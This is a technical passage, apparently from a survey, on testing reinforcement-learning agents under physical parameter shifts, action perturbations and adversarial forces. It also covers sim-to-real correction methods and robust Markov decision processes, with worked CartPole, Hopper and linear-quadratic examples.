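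Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take this approach with two or three constants per task. In their "random" environments, each constant comes from an interval around its default. In their "extreme" environments, it comes from one of two intervals on either side of that range. For example, a multiplier on their Hopper's motor forces has a default of 0.75, a random range of 0.60 to 0.90, and extreme ranges of 0.40 to 0.60 and 0.90 to 1.10. All the constants are extreme at once in the extreme environments, so the results don't show how an agent copes with, for example, a very weak motor in an otherwise normal body.

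Shifts can reinforce each other or cancel out. In CartPole, halving the push while doubling the cart's mass cuts the cart's acceleration to about a quarter. But doubling the push, the cart's mass and the pole's mass together leaves the motion unchanged, because every ratio in the equations stays the same. The distance between two settings of θ is therefore an unreliable measure of the distance between their kernels.

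### Fixed and drifting constants

Some mismatches are constant, such as a wrongly measured mass, while others change as the machine is used. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, for which road conditions, brightness and tyre pressure vary over time.

In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) test agents with a physical parameter drawn once per episode, which they call a domain shift, and with one redrawn at every step, which they call environmental noise. Redrawing at every step makes sense for gusts of wind, one of their examples, but not for the mass of a leg.

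If the simulator redraws θ independently at every step from a distribution p(θ), the result is an ordinary Markov decision process whose kernel is the average over the family:

P̄(s′ | s, a) = ∫ P_θ(s′ | s, a) p(θ) dθ

With one draw per episode, the error builds up over the episode instead of averaging out, just as it does with a constant offset in the action. But a parameter that stays fixed also leaves evidence in the agent's experience. In CartPole with a weak push, a policy with memory could detect that the cart keeps responding weakly and push for longer, which a policy that sees only the current state cannot do.

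Constants can also drift gradually. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) provides several schedules that update a constant at a set interval of episodes and keep it between a minimum and a maximum. The constant may wander at random, drift in one direction until it reaches its limit, or drift to the limit and then jump back. One-way drift is a natural model of wear, and the jump back might represent a repair.

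For a frozen policy without memory, drift between episodes adds little to a set of fixed tests. Each episode's expected return depends only on the parameter's value during that episode, so the average return under drift is a weighted average of the returns at fixed values. Drift between episodes matters more for an agent that keeps learning. Fixed tests don't cover drift within an episode, where the machine can change halfway through a movement. Chen and colleagues allow for this with shifts that ramp up, switch on suddenly or oscillate.

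### Plausible and arbitrary ranges

Testers seldom base their parameter ranges on measurements of a real machine. Packer and colleagues chose theirs by hand so that a policy trained at the default values would struggle in the random environments and fail in the extreme ones. This is a sensible way to separate good training methods from bad ones, but it means that ordinary agents failed at those levels partly because the ranges were chosen to make them fail. Their failure does not show how often a real machine would cause the same result.

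Some ranges are very wide. *Trajectory-wise Multiple Choice Learning for Dynamics Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains HalfCheetah agents at mass settings between 0.25 and 2.5 and tests them at 0.1, 0.15, 2.75 and 3.0. These settings appear to be multiples of the normal mass, in which case the heaviest robot has 30 times the mass of the lightest. A heavy load might triple a small robot's mass, but a robot in service would not lose nine tenths of its mass. The paper's test range for Hopper is narrower, from 0.25 to 2.0.

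Chen and colleagues apply the same levels, 0.6 to 1.4, to gravity, body shape and motor strength in their walking and running tasks. This makes the results easy to compare, but an average over the three gives an unrealistic 40% fall in gravity the same weight as a realistic fault, a motor that delivers 40% less torque than expected. No choice of range can show whether real robots differ from their simulators mainly in constants like these.

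### Parameters that act on the action

Like the gear discussed earlier, CartPole's push force and MuJoCo's actuator range are simulator constants that act on the command before it moves anything. If the altered machine always responds to an action a as the nominal machine would to some other permitted action ã, the parameter shift is also an action perturbation.

HalfCheetah with weakened motors passes this check. With motors at 120% strength, it fails whenever the policy uses full torque, because the equivalent command, 1.2, is outside the permitted range. CartPole with half the push also fails, strictly speaking, because the agent can only push left or right at full force. It passes if we allow forces in between.

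Narrowing the actuator range clips large commands, which is the saturation fault described earlier. Widening the range does nothing if the policy never outputs more than 1, so a test at "+50% actuator range" may not perturb anything. Some training software scales the policy's output to fill the allowed range, in which case narrowing the range weakens every command instead of clipping the large ones.

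Panaganti and colleagues' Hopper tests include this constant, but some of their training data came from an agent that had itself trained with the range cut to −0.85 to 0.85. The data therefore already partly reflected a moderately narrower range.

Scaling the gear matches scaling the command only for a plain motor, whose torque is proportional to the command. Many robots use position servos, which take a target angle as their command and push harder the further the joint is from it. In MuJoCo, the gear also scales the position that the servo reads. For a target u, a joint angle q, a gear G and a servo strength K, the torque without damping is

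G · K · (u − G·q)

Multiplying G by 0.8 reduces the angle-dependent part of the torque to 64% and the target-dependent part to 80%. Multiplying only the command u by 0.8 leaves the angle-dependent part unchanged, so the servo behaves like a full-strength servo with the wrong target rather than a weak servo.

Researchers draw the boundary between action and parameter perturbations in different places. Packer and colleagues list motor power, along with torso density and friction, as a constant of the environment. Zhao and colleagues divide the environment into sensing, actuation and motion, each with its own constants and noise, and put both motor wear and increased joint friction under actuation. Motor wear fits there, but joint friction also resists movements caused by gravity or by hitting the ground, even when the motor is off, and no change to the command can reproduce that exactly. Naming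 the constant and describing how it acts is therefore more useful in a test report than labeling the change an action or parameter perturbation.

CartPole's time step is another doubtful case. Doubling it makes each push last twice as long and means the agent can react only half as often, which is closer to a timing fault than to different physics. Doubling the time step also makes the simulation less accurate.

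### When the task itself gets easier or harder

Changing a physical parameter can raise the best return an agent could achieve, whereas randomly replacing its actions can only lower that return or leave it unchanged. Stronger motors let HalfCheetah run faster, and weaker gravity gives a falling robot more time to recover.

It is not always obvious whether changing a parameter makes a task easier or harder. Packer and colleagues write that a very light and long pole would be harder to balance in CartPole. In the equations above, a pole of twice the length falls more slowly, which gives the agent about 1.4 times as many steps to respond. But the cart also has to travel about twice as far to get back under the pole, and the track's length is limited. A moderately longer pole may well be easier to balance and an extremely long one harder. Making the pole lighter should make little difference.

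At the other extreme, a shift can make the task impossible. When the pole is at rest, a push can right it only if

tan φ < F / (M g)

With the nominal push of 10, the cart can right a pole leaning up to about 43 degrees, far beyond the 12 degrees at which the episode ends. With a push of 0.5, the limit drops to 0.046 radians. Gymnasium starts episodes with leans of up to 0.05 radians, so some of them are lost from the first step. With a push of 0.1, about four in five are lost whatever the agent does, so a low score at that level would not be evidence of a poor policy.

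A fall in return therefore has two parts. Write J(π, θ) for the return of policy π at constants θ, and J*(θ) for the best return that any policy can achieve there. If the trained policy π₀ is the best one for the nominal environment, then

J(π₀, θ₀) − J(π₀, θ) = [ J*(θ₀) − J*(θ) ] + [ J*(θ) − J(π₀, θ) ]

The first bracket is the change in task difficulty. The second is the return the policy loses because it trained on the wrong constants, and only this part shows fragility. Suppose an agent's return falls from 3,000 to 1,800 when the torso gets heavier, and the best possible return with the heavy torso is 2,000. Then 1,000 of the 1,200 lost points are due to the heavier body and 200 to the policy. Conversely, if stronger motors raise the best possible return to 4,000 and the agent still scores 3,000, the curve looks flat although the policy now falls 1,000 points short.

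J* is usually unknown, but a tester can estimate it by training a new agent in the altered copy. *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025) runs experiments of this kind for a different purpose, to test whether a new training algorithm keeps its advantage when the physics changes. It halves or doubles gravity, cart mass or pole mass in CartPole, one at a time, and trains ten agents from scratch in each of the six versions. The new algorithm learned stably across these versions, which suggests that shifts of this size leave the task solvable. An estimate from retraining can be too low, since training sometimes fails on a task that has a good solution.

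Without a comparison to agents trained in the shifted environment, the cause of a low score is a guess. Panaganti and colleagues found that their robust method did no better than an ordinary one under some shifts, including changes to Hopper's actuator range and thigh stiffness. They suggest that some shifts make the problem "really hard", especially if the training data poorly represents the changed constant. That may be right, but they did not train agents in the shifted environments, so it is unclear from their results whether the task had become too hard or the robust method failed to help.

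Changing a physical parameter can also change the score by changing the reward itself. Packer and colleagues point out that a heavier torso changes how much energy their simulated robots use, and therefore the reward, even if the robots walk just as far. They therefore count successes instead of adding up rewards. For HalfCheetah and Hopper, a success is walking 20 metres, whatever the robot weighs.

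## How far one kind of perturbation can stand in for the other

A robot that is heavier than the one its policy was trained on accelerates less, as if a force were opposing its motors. Researchers have used this similarity to argue that if disturbing an agent's actions can imitate a change in physics, an agent that withstands disturbed actions should also withstand a wrong mass or friction coefficient. One number, the strength of the disturbance, would then replace a separate range for every constant in the simulator. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor make this argument about mass, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar one about friction, which can act like extra forces opposing motion at the points of contact.

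### A load written as a torque

For a simple machine the argument is exact. Take an arm 0.5 metres long that turns about one motorised joint, and fix a 1 kg weight to its end. Let q be the arm's angle from hanging straight down, q̈ its angular acceleration, I its inertia without the weight, G(q) the torque that gravity exerts on the bare arm, and τ the motor's torque. The weight adds 0.25 to the inertia and up to 4.9 newton-metres to the pull of gravity:

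(I + 0.25) q̈ + G(q) + 4.9 sin q = τ

Moving the two new terms to the right gives

I q̈ + G(q) = τ − 0.25 q̈ − 4.9 sin q

The left side now describes the bare arm. If the simulator keeps the bare arm but adds w = −0.25 q̈ − 4.9 sin q to the motor's torque, the arm moves exactly as it would with the weight.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, do the same for a whole robot. They split every term in the simulator's equation of motion into its nominal value and a deviation, written here with Δ, and collect the deviations on the side of the motors:

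extra torque = Δτ_motor − (ΔM q̈ + ΔC + ΔG + Δτ_contact)

M is the robot's inertia, C covers the forces that arise from its own motion, G is gravity and τ_contact is the torque from contact with the ground. Changing the simulator's constants is therefore equivalent to adding a torque that depends on what the robot is doing. The simulator's equations fix the form of that torque, so no choice of constants can reproduce a kind of motor friction that the equations leave out.

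### Where the imitation fails

The arm has one joint and one motor, so changing the motor's action can reproduce any change in the arm's motion. CartPole has two moving parts, the cart and the pole, but the agent can push only the cart. Doubling the cart's mass has almost the same effect on both parts as cutting the push from 10 to about 5.1, so a changed action imitates it well. No single push can imitate doubling the pole's length, because it would take a push of 10 to make the cart move at the right speed and a push of 5 to make the pole tip at the right speed.

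Legged robots have the same problem more severely because their bodies aren't bolted to the ground. While Hopper is in the air, its joint torques can change its posture but not how fast its centre of mass falls. If gravity doubles, no disturbance of the three torques can reproduce the faster fall. For this reason, Cha and colleagues include the motion of the robot's base in their equation, and in training they push the base directly as well as disturbing the joints. They leave out twisting disturbances of the base, which they assume are negligible.

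The action that imitates a parameter change must also be within the motor's range. When the arm moves down, the weight on it pulls in the same direction as the motor. If the policy already commands full downward torque, imitating the weight takes more torque than the motor can produce. For the same reason, an action perturbation can't imitate the motors at 120% strength in the earlier case.

Finally, the disturbance has to take the right value in each state. The gravity part of the arm's disturbance is −4.9 newton-metres when the arm is horizontal on one side, zero when it hangs down and +4.9 when it is horizontal on the other side. Random noise of the same typical size has the right sign only half the time, and its effects partly cancel from step to step. But the weight keeps pulling in the same direction while the arm stays on one side.

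### A one-line example

A system with a single number as its state shows how much this last condition matters:

x′ = 1.2x + b(u + w)

Here x is an error that the controller should keep near zero, such as a platform's tilt, and x′ is the error one step later. Without control, the error grows by 20% per step. The policy is u = −0.8x. The actuator's strength is b, with a nominal value of 1, and w is a disturbance of the action. In the nominal environment, w is zero and the error shrinks from x to 0.4x at each step.

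| Perturbation | Next state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise with variance σ² | 0.4x + w | Stable for every σ; the variance of x settles at about 1.19σ² |
| Worst-case push of at most W | 0.4x + w | Stable for every W; the error never settles above about 1.67W |
| Constant change of b | (1.2 − 0.8b)x | Diverges if b falls below 0.25 |
| Random replacement | 0.4x, or 1.2x plus a random action with probability ε | Mean square diverges if ε exceeds about 0.66 |

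The variance under additive noise satisfies V = 0.16V + σ², so V = σ²/0.84. More noise makes the error proportionally larger but never makes it grow without limit over time. A test with additive noise would therefore not reveal, at any σ, that the policy fails when the actuator loses more than three quarters of its strength.

A disturbance of the action can reproduce the effect of the weak actuator if it depends on the state. At b = 0.2 the error grows by 4% per step, and the disturbance w = 0.64x has the same effect when the actuator is at nominal strength. This disturbance grows with the error, so a disturbance with a fixed upper limit cannot keep matching it, even if an adversary chooses the bounded disturbance.

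Random replacement comes closer to a weak actuator, because it removes part of the policy's control rather than adding to it. If the random actions average zero, the average next state is (0.4 + 0.8ε)x, the same as with an actuator of strength 1 − ε. The two still differ in single runs. With an actuator at 30% strength, the error shrinks by 4% per step in every run. Random replacement at ε = 0.7 has the same average effect, but it multiplies the mean square of the error by 0.16 + 1.28ε, or about 1.06, at every step, because a few runs with long streaks of replaced actions reach enormous errors.

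### Optimal under noise, fragile to a wrong constant

Adding noise during training does not necessarily help either. In the standard *linear-quadratic* problem of control theory, the system is linear and the cost of each step is a weighted sum of the squared state and the squared action. Suppose the future cost from state x is p·x² plus a constant. After action u, with b = 1 and zero-mean noise of variance σ², the expected future cost is

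p(1.2x + u)² + pσ² + constant

The noise contributes only pσ², which does not depend on what the controller does, so the best action is the same at any noise level, including zero. The policy u = −0.8x is optimal when the squared error is weighted 1.04 times as heavily as the squared action. With these weights, an agent that learns perfectly under additive noise of any strength will arrive at this policy and will still fail when b drops below 0.25.

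Other perturbations in training do change the optimal policy. With random replacement at ε = 0.3 and the same cost function, it becomes roughly u = −0.91x, because an error left uncorrected now may stay uncorrected at the next step too. If an adversary chooses w to raise the cost but incurs a penalty of 8w², the best reply is about u = −0.89x. In both cases the actuator can weaken to about 0.22 times its nominal strength before the system diverges. This is a small improvement, and the two new policies tolerate an actuator only up to about 2.4 or 2.5 times the nominal strength, compared with 2.75 times for the original policy.

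All these policies observe x exactly. Optimal linear-quadratic controllers with full observation have a guaranteed safety margin. In continuous time, they stay stable even if the actuator's strength falls by half. Many machines, however, have only noisy sensors that show part of the state. The standard optimal controller then estimates the state with a *Kalman filter*, which combines the measurements with predictions from a model of the machine. In *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, Doyle (1978) proved that these controllers have no guaranteed margin, using a counterexample with only two state variables.

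*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a discrete-time version of the example. The controller is optimal for a system with strong noise in its motion and some in its measurements, but the system is stable only while the actuator's strength stays between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the nominal value, so a motor that is 0.1% too strong makes it unstable. The filter predicts the system's motion from the nominal constants, so when a constant is wrong, the controller also acts on a wrong estimate of the state.

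Doyle found that no single margin is guaranteed for every such controller, but a particular one may be much more robust. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) calculates how much model error a given controller of this type can tolerate. The amount is above zero but depends on the problem, which is consistent with Doyle's result.

Neural-network agents differ from these controllers in ways that can make noise more useful. A linear controller that is correct near zero is correct everywhere, but a network learns only from the states it visits, and noise makes it visit more of them. Rewards are also rarely quadratic. In CliffWalking, the penalty for falling is so abrupt that random actions change the best route. Training with noise may well help an agent cope with changed physics, but there is no mathematical guarantee that it will.

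### Fixed shifts leave evidence

The one-line example shows how an agent with memory can detect a weak actuator. The agent knows x, u and the next state x′, so it can calculate x′ − 1.2x, which equals b(u + w), at each step. Additive noise makes an estimate of b from a single step unreliable, but the noise averages out over many steps. With b near 1, a simple regression over n steps estimates b with a standard error of about 1.15/√n, or 0.11 after 100 steps. This standard error doesn't depend on the size of the noise, because more noise also makes x larger, which leads to larger corrective actions from which to estimate b. Once the agent knows that b is 0.2, it can switch to u = −4x and shrink the error to 0.4x again, provided the motor's range allows actions five times as large.

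Past noise contains no information about the next value of w. An agent can learn the variance, but in the linear-quadratic problem the best action does not depend on it. Under random replacement, the agent could estimate ε but not predict which actions the environment will replace. A test with fresh noise therefore does not measure an adaptive agent's main ability, while a test with fixed constants can make that agent look robust even though it would be no better than others against unpredictable faults.

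A disturbance that depends on the state in the same way throughout an episode is closer to a parameter shift in this respect, because it leaves the same kind of evidence.

### Trained against forces, tested on changed masses

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) is the best-known early test of substituting one kind of perturbation for the other. Its adversary applies forces to points on the body: the middle of the pole in a pendulum task, Hopper's foot, or HalfCheetah's torso and both feet. Because these forces bypass the motors, they can have effects that no change to the agent's action could. When Hopper's foot is on the ground, the trained adversary pushes to counteract gravity and reduce friction, directly imitating changed physics even though the training changes no physical constants.

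*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* compares 50 policies per task trained against an adversary that applies forces with 50 trained by TRPO, a standard algorithm without an adversary. On HalfCheetah, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, the force-trained agents kept a higher return when the torso's mass or the friction was changed. Part of that lead was already present in the unchanged environment, where the best force-trained policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah against 5,093 for the best TRPO policy, and 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2d. The paper also does not compare this with training against random forces, so it does not show whether the adversary was necessary.

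Two years later, *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* moved the adversary into the action itself, in two versions. In the *probabilistic* version, the adversary's action ā replaces the agent's action a with probability α. In the *noisy* version, the machine always executes a blend:

ã = (1 − α)a + αā

In both the probabilistic and the noisy versions, the agent looks for the policy with the best return against the worst-case adversary. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor liken the probabilistic version to a sudden push and the noisy version to an error in the robot's mass.

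The blend can reproduce some physical changes exactly. With α = 0.1, the adversary can match any loss of motor strength up to 20%. It picks ā = −a for the full 20% and a value between −a and a for a smaller loss. To make the motor 10% stronger, it would have to pick ā = 2a, which is out of range whenever the agent uses more than half its maximum torque.

For the probabilistic version, the paper proves that the problem is a special case of a robust decision process, in which a policy has to do well under the worst of a whole set of kernels. If the adversary follows a fixed rule π̄, the agent faces an ordinary environment with the kernel

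P′(s′ | s, a) = (1 − α) P(s′ | s, a) + α Σ_b π̄(b | s) P(s′ | s, b)

Each possible rule gives one such kernel and a reward function altered in the same way. Choosing the worst rule is therefore the same as choosing the worst environment in the set, so a policy that is optimal against the adversary is optimal for that worst case.

Every kernel in the proof's set mixes outcomes that the nominal robot could produce with one of its own actions, so the set usually excludes a heavier robot. In CartPole, a first push from rest moves the nominal cart left or right at about 0.195 metres per second, but moves a cart of twice the mass at only 0.099. An adversary that reverses about a quarter of the pushes can match the heavier cart's average velocity, but each push from rest still moves the nominal cart at about 0.195 metres per second.

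Whether robustness to action perturbations carries over to changes in mass is therefore an empirical question. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor chose their settings on Hopper by testing agents over a range of masses not used in training, with five training runs per setting and 100 test episodes per run. No adversary acted during the tests. The probabilistic version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while the noisy version's performance varied erratically with its settings. The probabilistic version also outperformed the noisy one on Hopper, although the noisy one was supposed to resemble a mass error. On most of the other simulated robots, both versions did better than DDPG, the algorithm they build on.

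The noisy and probabilistic versions also beat plain DDPG when nothing was perturbed, which makes the cause of their advantage hard to identify. In a further experiment, the adversary was used only to calculate the updates, not to collect training data. The noisy version kept most of its advantage, so at least some of the benefit seems to come from a steadier learning process rather than from practice with disturbed actions. The probabilistic version did need that practice. It also did worse than plain DDPG on InvertedPendulum, a pole-balancing task, perhaps because the adversary was too strong there or because the settings were taken from Hopper, another task.

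In a recent comparison with more training runs, the results depended heavily on the task. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, trained 20 agents with each of seven methods on two pole-balancing tasks and then changed the masses. Their own method, CoDRA, uses an adversary that pushes on the pole but gains little from pushing harder unless the damage grows faster than the effort. The table gives the average cost (lower is better) on InvertedPendulum at the worst combination of masses.

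| Training | Cost at the worst masses |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization of the masses | 11.8 |
| CoDRA | 16.7 |
| No perturbation | 19.4 |
| Probabilistic action adversary | 20.3 |
| Ordinary force adversary | 21.9 |
| Noisy action adversary | 28.7 |
| Random forces | 39.2 |

Agents trained with varied masses did best here, and random forces doubled the cost compared with no perturbation. On a harder task with two poles, one hinged on top of the other, random forces were the best of the six existing methods at eight of nine mass combinations. CoDRA did even better at those eight, but its average lead over random forces across all nine was within the variation between training runs. Both methods beat domain randomization, even though its agents had trained on the whole range of masses in the test.

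In the ninth combination, a light lower pole with a heavy upper one, the probabilistic action adversary had the lowest cost, 1.7, against 6.2 for CoDRA and 6.8 for the ordinary force adversary. Lee and Lee have not tested an explanation for this reversal. Using their library of robust algorithms, Chen and colleagues likewise found that what a method was designed to resist does not predict where it performs well.

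### Random forces on real robots

Changing masses in a simulator is only a proxy for the errors that matter on a real robot. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) made the comparison on a real robot arm. They trained policies in simulation for three tasks: moving the hand to a point, pushing a block to a target, and tilting a plate so that an object slides to a target. Some policies were trained with domain randomization, which varied up to 67 parameters. For others, they kept those parameters fixed and applied new random forces at each time step to every moving part of the simulation, including the block. The forces averaged zero, and only their ranges, at most 13 numbers, needed tuning.

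The table gives the number of successes in 21 real attempts at each of the first two tasks, for policies that saw only the current observation and for policies with memory.

| Training | Reaching, no memory | Reaching, memory | Pushing, no memory | Pushing, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered simulator | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Domain randomization | 13 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Random forces | 18 | 2 | 17 | 8 |
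| Random forces and observation noise | 15 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

Almost every policy failed at sliding. The memoryless policy trained with random forces succeeded once in seven attempts and dropped the object in four, while its counterpart trained with domain randomization never dropped the object but never reached the target. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did no worse than domain randomization, because the ranking was less clear when they compared returns instead of successes. They needed several days to tune domain randomization and a few hours to tune the forces. They deliberately limited the tuning for each task, so domain randomization might still do better when engineers spend months on it.

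Identifying a fixed shift is possible in principle, but the policies with memory showed no benefit from it. Episodes lasted six to eight seconds, with ten decisions per second, which left little time to gather evidence and then use it. A separate network trained to estimate the simulator's constants from recent motion had an average error of 11% to 13% of each constant's range, even in simulation. Different combinations of constants can also produce the same motion, as with CartPole's push and masses.

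Cha and colleagues tried a disturbance that depends on the robot's state, as their derivation implies it should. At the start of each episode, they give a small neural network random weights and keep them fixed throughout. The network takes in the robot's state and outputs extra torques of up to 50 newton-metres at the joints and extra forces of up to 80 newtons on the base. The network is not fitted to any real robot, so the policy has to cope with thousands of different made-up errors. The policy also has a memory, and half of the simulated robots train without any disturbance.

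They compared this with domain randomization and with a version of random force injection, on a simulated TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall and about 100 kg. The policies received a command to walk at 0.8 metres per second. The table gives the average speeds they reached.

| Test | Domain randomization | Random forces | Random state-dependent torques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal joints | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
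| Damping and joint friction at the top of the randomization range | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Springs added to the joints | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

No policy was trained with springs, and training with state-dependent torques prepared the robot best for them. Cha and colleagues ran the test in MuJoCo, where joint stiffness is an ordinary constant that their domain randomization could have included but did not. They nonetheless present the springs as physics that domain randomization cannot capture. Their domain-randomized policy is also a weak baseline, since it walked at only half the commanded speed with nominal joints.

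A second test combined soft ground, rough terrain and altered feet. All three domain-randomized policies fell within six seconds. Two of the three policies trained with random forces fell later, and all three trained with state-dependent torques were still walking after a minute, at an average of 0.47 metres per second. The methods ranked in the same order when the real robot walked on a thick gym mat, where every domain-randomized policy fell, some policies trained with random forces fell, and none trained with state-dependent torques did. On a normal laboratory floor, all the methods worked about equally well.

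In one of the simulated tests, random forces were a poor substitute for domain randomization. When the physical constants varied within the ranges used for domain randomization, 94% of domain-randomized robots stayed up for 20 seconds, compared with 82% of those trained with random forces. Robots trained with state-dependent torques reached 99.7%, although their training had varied none of these constants, only the delay before an action takes effect. This is the strongest evidence here that disturbances at the joints and base can replace parameter changes in training, though it comes from one research group's work on one robot.

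### Correcting a simulator by changing actions

If a change of physics can act like a change of action, engineers can also use this in reverse, to make a wrong simulator behave like the real machine. Hanna and Stone (2017), in *Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, did this for the NAO, a small humanoid robot. Their method has four steps:

1. Run a policy on the real robot and in the simulator, and record both.
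2. From the real data, train a model f that predicts what the real robot will do after action a in state s.
3. From the simulated data, train an inverse model h that gives the action needed to produce a given movement in the simulator.
4. While training a new policy in the simulator, replace each action a with ã = h(s, f(s, a)).

The policy chooses a, and the simulator executes whatever action makes the simulated joints move as the real ones would have under a. This has the form of an action perturbation, but it is learned, depends on the state, and replaces a corrected set of constants. *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) explicitly states that, from the agent's side, altering its actions is equivalent to changing the transition function.

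With two rounds of this procedure, Hanna and Stone raised the NAO's walking speed from 19.5 to 28.0 centimetres per second, starting from one of the fastest walks available at the time. To test whether random noise would have worked as well as the learned correction, they also ran ten trials of each method with a more detailed simulator in place of the robot. Training with random action noise improved the walk by 19% on average and failed to find a stable improvement in five trials. The learned correction improved it by 22% on average and failed in one trial. With neither correction nor noise, seven trials failed.

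The method requires every real movement to have a simulated action that reproduces it. Hanna and Stone expect this to hold often, since a simulated motor can usually push a little harder or softer, but to fail during contact, when outside forces resist the robot. They also match only joint positions, so the simulated body as a whole can still move differently from the real one. *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020) keeps the idea but trains a separate agent to make the correction, and *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control* (2025) applies the approach to traffic control.

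A correction that always gives the same action in the same situation cannot imitate randomness. Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, show this on a cliff-walking task in which the "real" environment sometimes moves the agent in a random direction. The original method predicts only the most likely next state, so its agent never learns about these random moves and walks along the edge. Their version samples the predicted state from a probability distribution, and its agent learns to stay away from the edge.

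Both versions of the correction were then tested with changed physics and random actions together, for example on a HalfCheetah that was 43% heavier and had noisy motors. The stochastic version did better than the original as the noise increased. On a real NAO walking over turf with foam underneath, where the ground differs slightly at every step, the two versions reached almost the same speed after two rounds, about 18 centimetres per second. However, the robot fell in all ten runs with the original version and in only one of ten with the stochastic version.

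## Where perturbed environments fall in the theory of robust decision processes

A perturbation test measures how well a finished policy performs in a few altered environments. Some researchers seek a stronger result, a policy whose return they can guarantee in advance for every environment in a set around the simulator. The guarantee applies to a perturbation test if the test environment belongs to that set. Several standard sets include random replacement at a low rate, but they exclude a CartPole cart that is 1% heavier than in training unless they are made so large that the guarantee is useless.

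### Worst-case values and the robust Bellman equation

Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published the framework of robust Markov decision processes in 2005, though *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. A *robust Markov decision process* has the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor as an ordinary one, but it replaces the single transition kernel with an *uncertainty set* U, a collection of kernels around the nominal kernel P₀. The framework assumes that the real system's kernel lies somewhere in this set (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022, *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*).

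The *worst-case value* of a policy π in state s is its expected return under whichever kernel in U is worst for it:

V^π(s) = min over P in U of E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ], starting from s

We can picture an adversary who knows the policy and then picks the kernel. A *robust policy* is one with the highest worst-case value.

The set usually contains infinitely many kernels, so nobody can try them one by one. The 2005 papers avoid this by letting the adversary pick a next-state distribution separately for each state s and action a, from a smaller set U(s, a). The best achievable worst-case value then satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*:

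V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Without the inner minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, in which a state's value is the reward of the best action plus the discounted value of what follows. To solve the robust version, one starts from any guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

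Panaganti and Kalathil also prove that this effort can be worthwhile. They construct a case in which the best policy for the nominal kernel does as badly under the worst kernel as a policy that acts at random, while a robust policy does much better.

### Three uncertainty sets

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The *total variation ball* of radius R contains every next-state distribution within distance R of the nominal one. The adversary does the most damage by moving probability R from the best next states to the worst state in the state space.

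An *R-contamination* set has a simpler form:

U(s, a) = { (1 − R) P₀(· | s, a) + R q : q any distribution over states }

With probability 1 − R the next state follows the nominal kernel, and with probability R it can come from any distribution. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) notes that the resulting set of kernels lies inside the total variation ball of radius R, because mixing in a share R of another distribution changes the nominal one by at most R in total variation. In a deterministic simulator the two sets are identical, because any distribution within R of one that gives an outcome probability 1 must still give that outcome at least 1 − R.

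For R-contamination, robust Q-learning needs only one change to the standard update. After the agent takes action a in state s of the nominal simulator, receives r and arrives in s′, it sets

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ(1 − R) V(s′) + γR · min over all x of V(x) ]

Here η is the learning rate and V(x) is the highest Q-value in state x. The agent never has to experience a bad jump, since it can look up the lowest value it knows of.

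Hwang and Hong object that this set includes jumps that could never happen. A gust may push a drone to a nearby position, but not to any position at all. Their *adjacent R-contamination* set therefore restricts q to the neighbours of s, meaning the states that the nominal simulator can reach from s in one step with at least one action. The update becomes

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ(1 − R) V(s′) + γR · min over neighbours x of s of V(x) ]

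Hwang and Hong work with costs instead of rewards, so their formulas have a maximum where the formulas here have a minimum. In a small grid world, their program keeps a list of the next states it has seen from each state. For tasks with too many states to list, they train a second, "pessimistic" agent to collect as little reward as possible. This agent acts from the same states as the main agent, and the value of the state it reaches replaces the minimum.

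The restriction matters because, without it, the last term of the update is the same number for every state and action. The robust Bellman equation for R-contamination is then an ordinary Bellman equation with a constant added to every reward and a discount factor of γ(1 − R) instead of γ. Its solution is the policy of an ordinary agent that gives less weight to future rewards, and nothing in it depends on which states are close to danger.

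The table shows this consequence in CliffWalking, with undiscounted returns for two of the routes calculated earlier. For the worst cases, each cliff cell counts as a state where the agent loses 100 points and returns to the start. The worst cases also include falls from the start cell, which the random replacement column leaves out.

| Route | Nominal | Random replacement, ε = 0.1 | Worst case, adjacent set, R = 0.1 | Worst case, full R-contamination, R = 0.1 |
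|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the cliff | −13 | −44 | −250 | −320 |
| Top row | −17 | −17 | −38 | −545 |

Under full R-contamination, the adversary can send the agent off the cliff from any cell, including those in the top row. A longer route only adds chances to fall, so the robust choice is the short route along the edge. Hwang and Hong's agent trained on this set indeed failed to learn a safe route. Under the adjacent set, the agent can fall only from cells next to the cliff, so the top row is clearly the better route.

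### Random replacement lies inside all three

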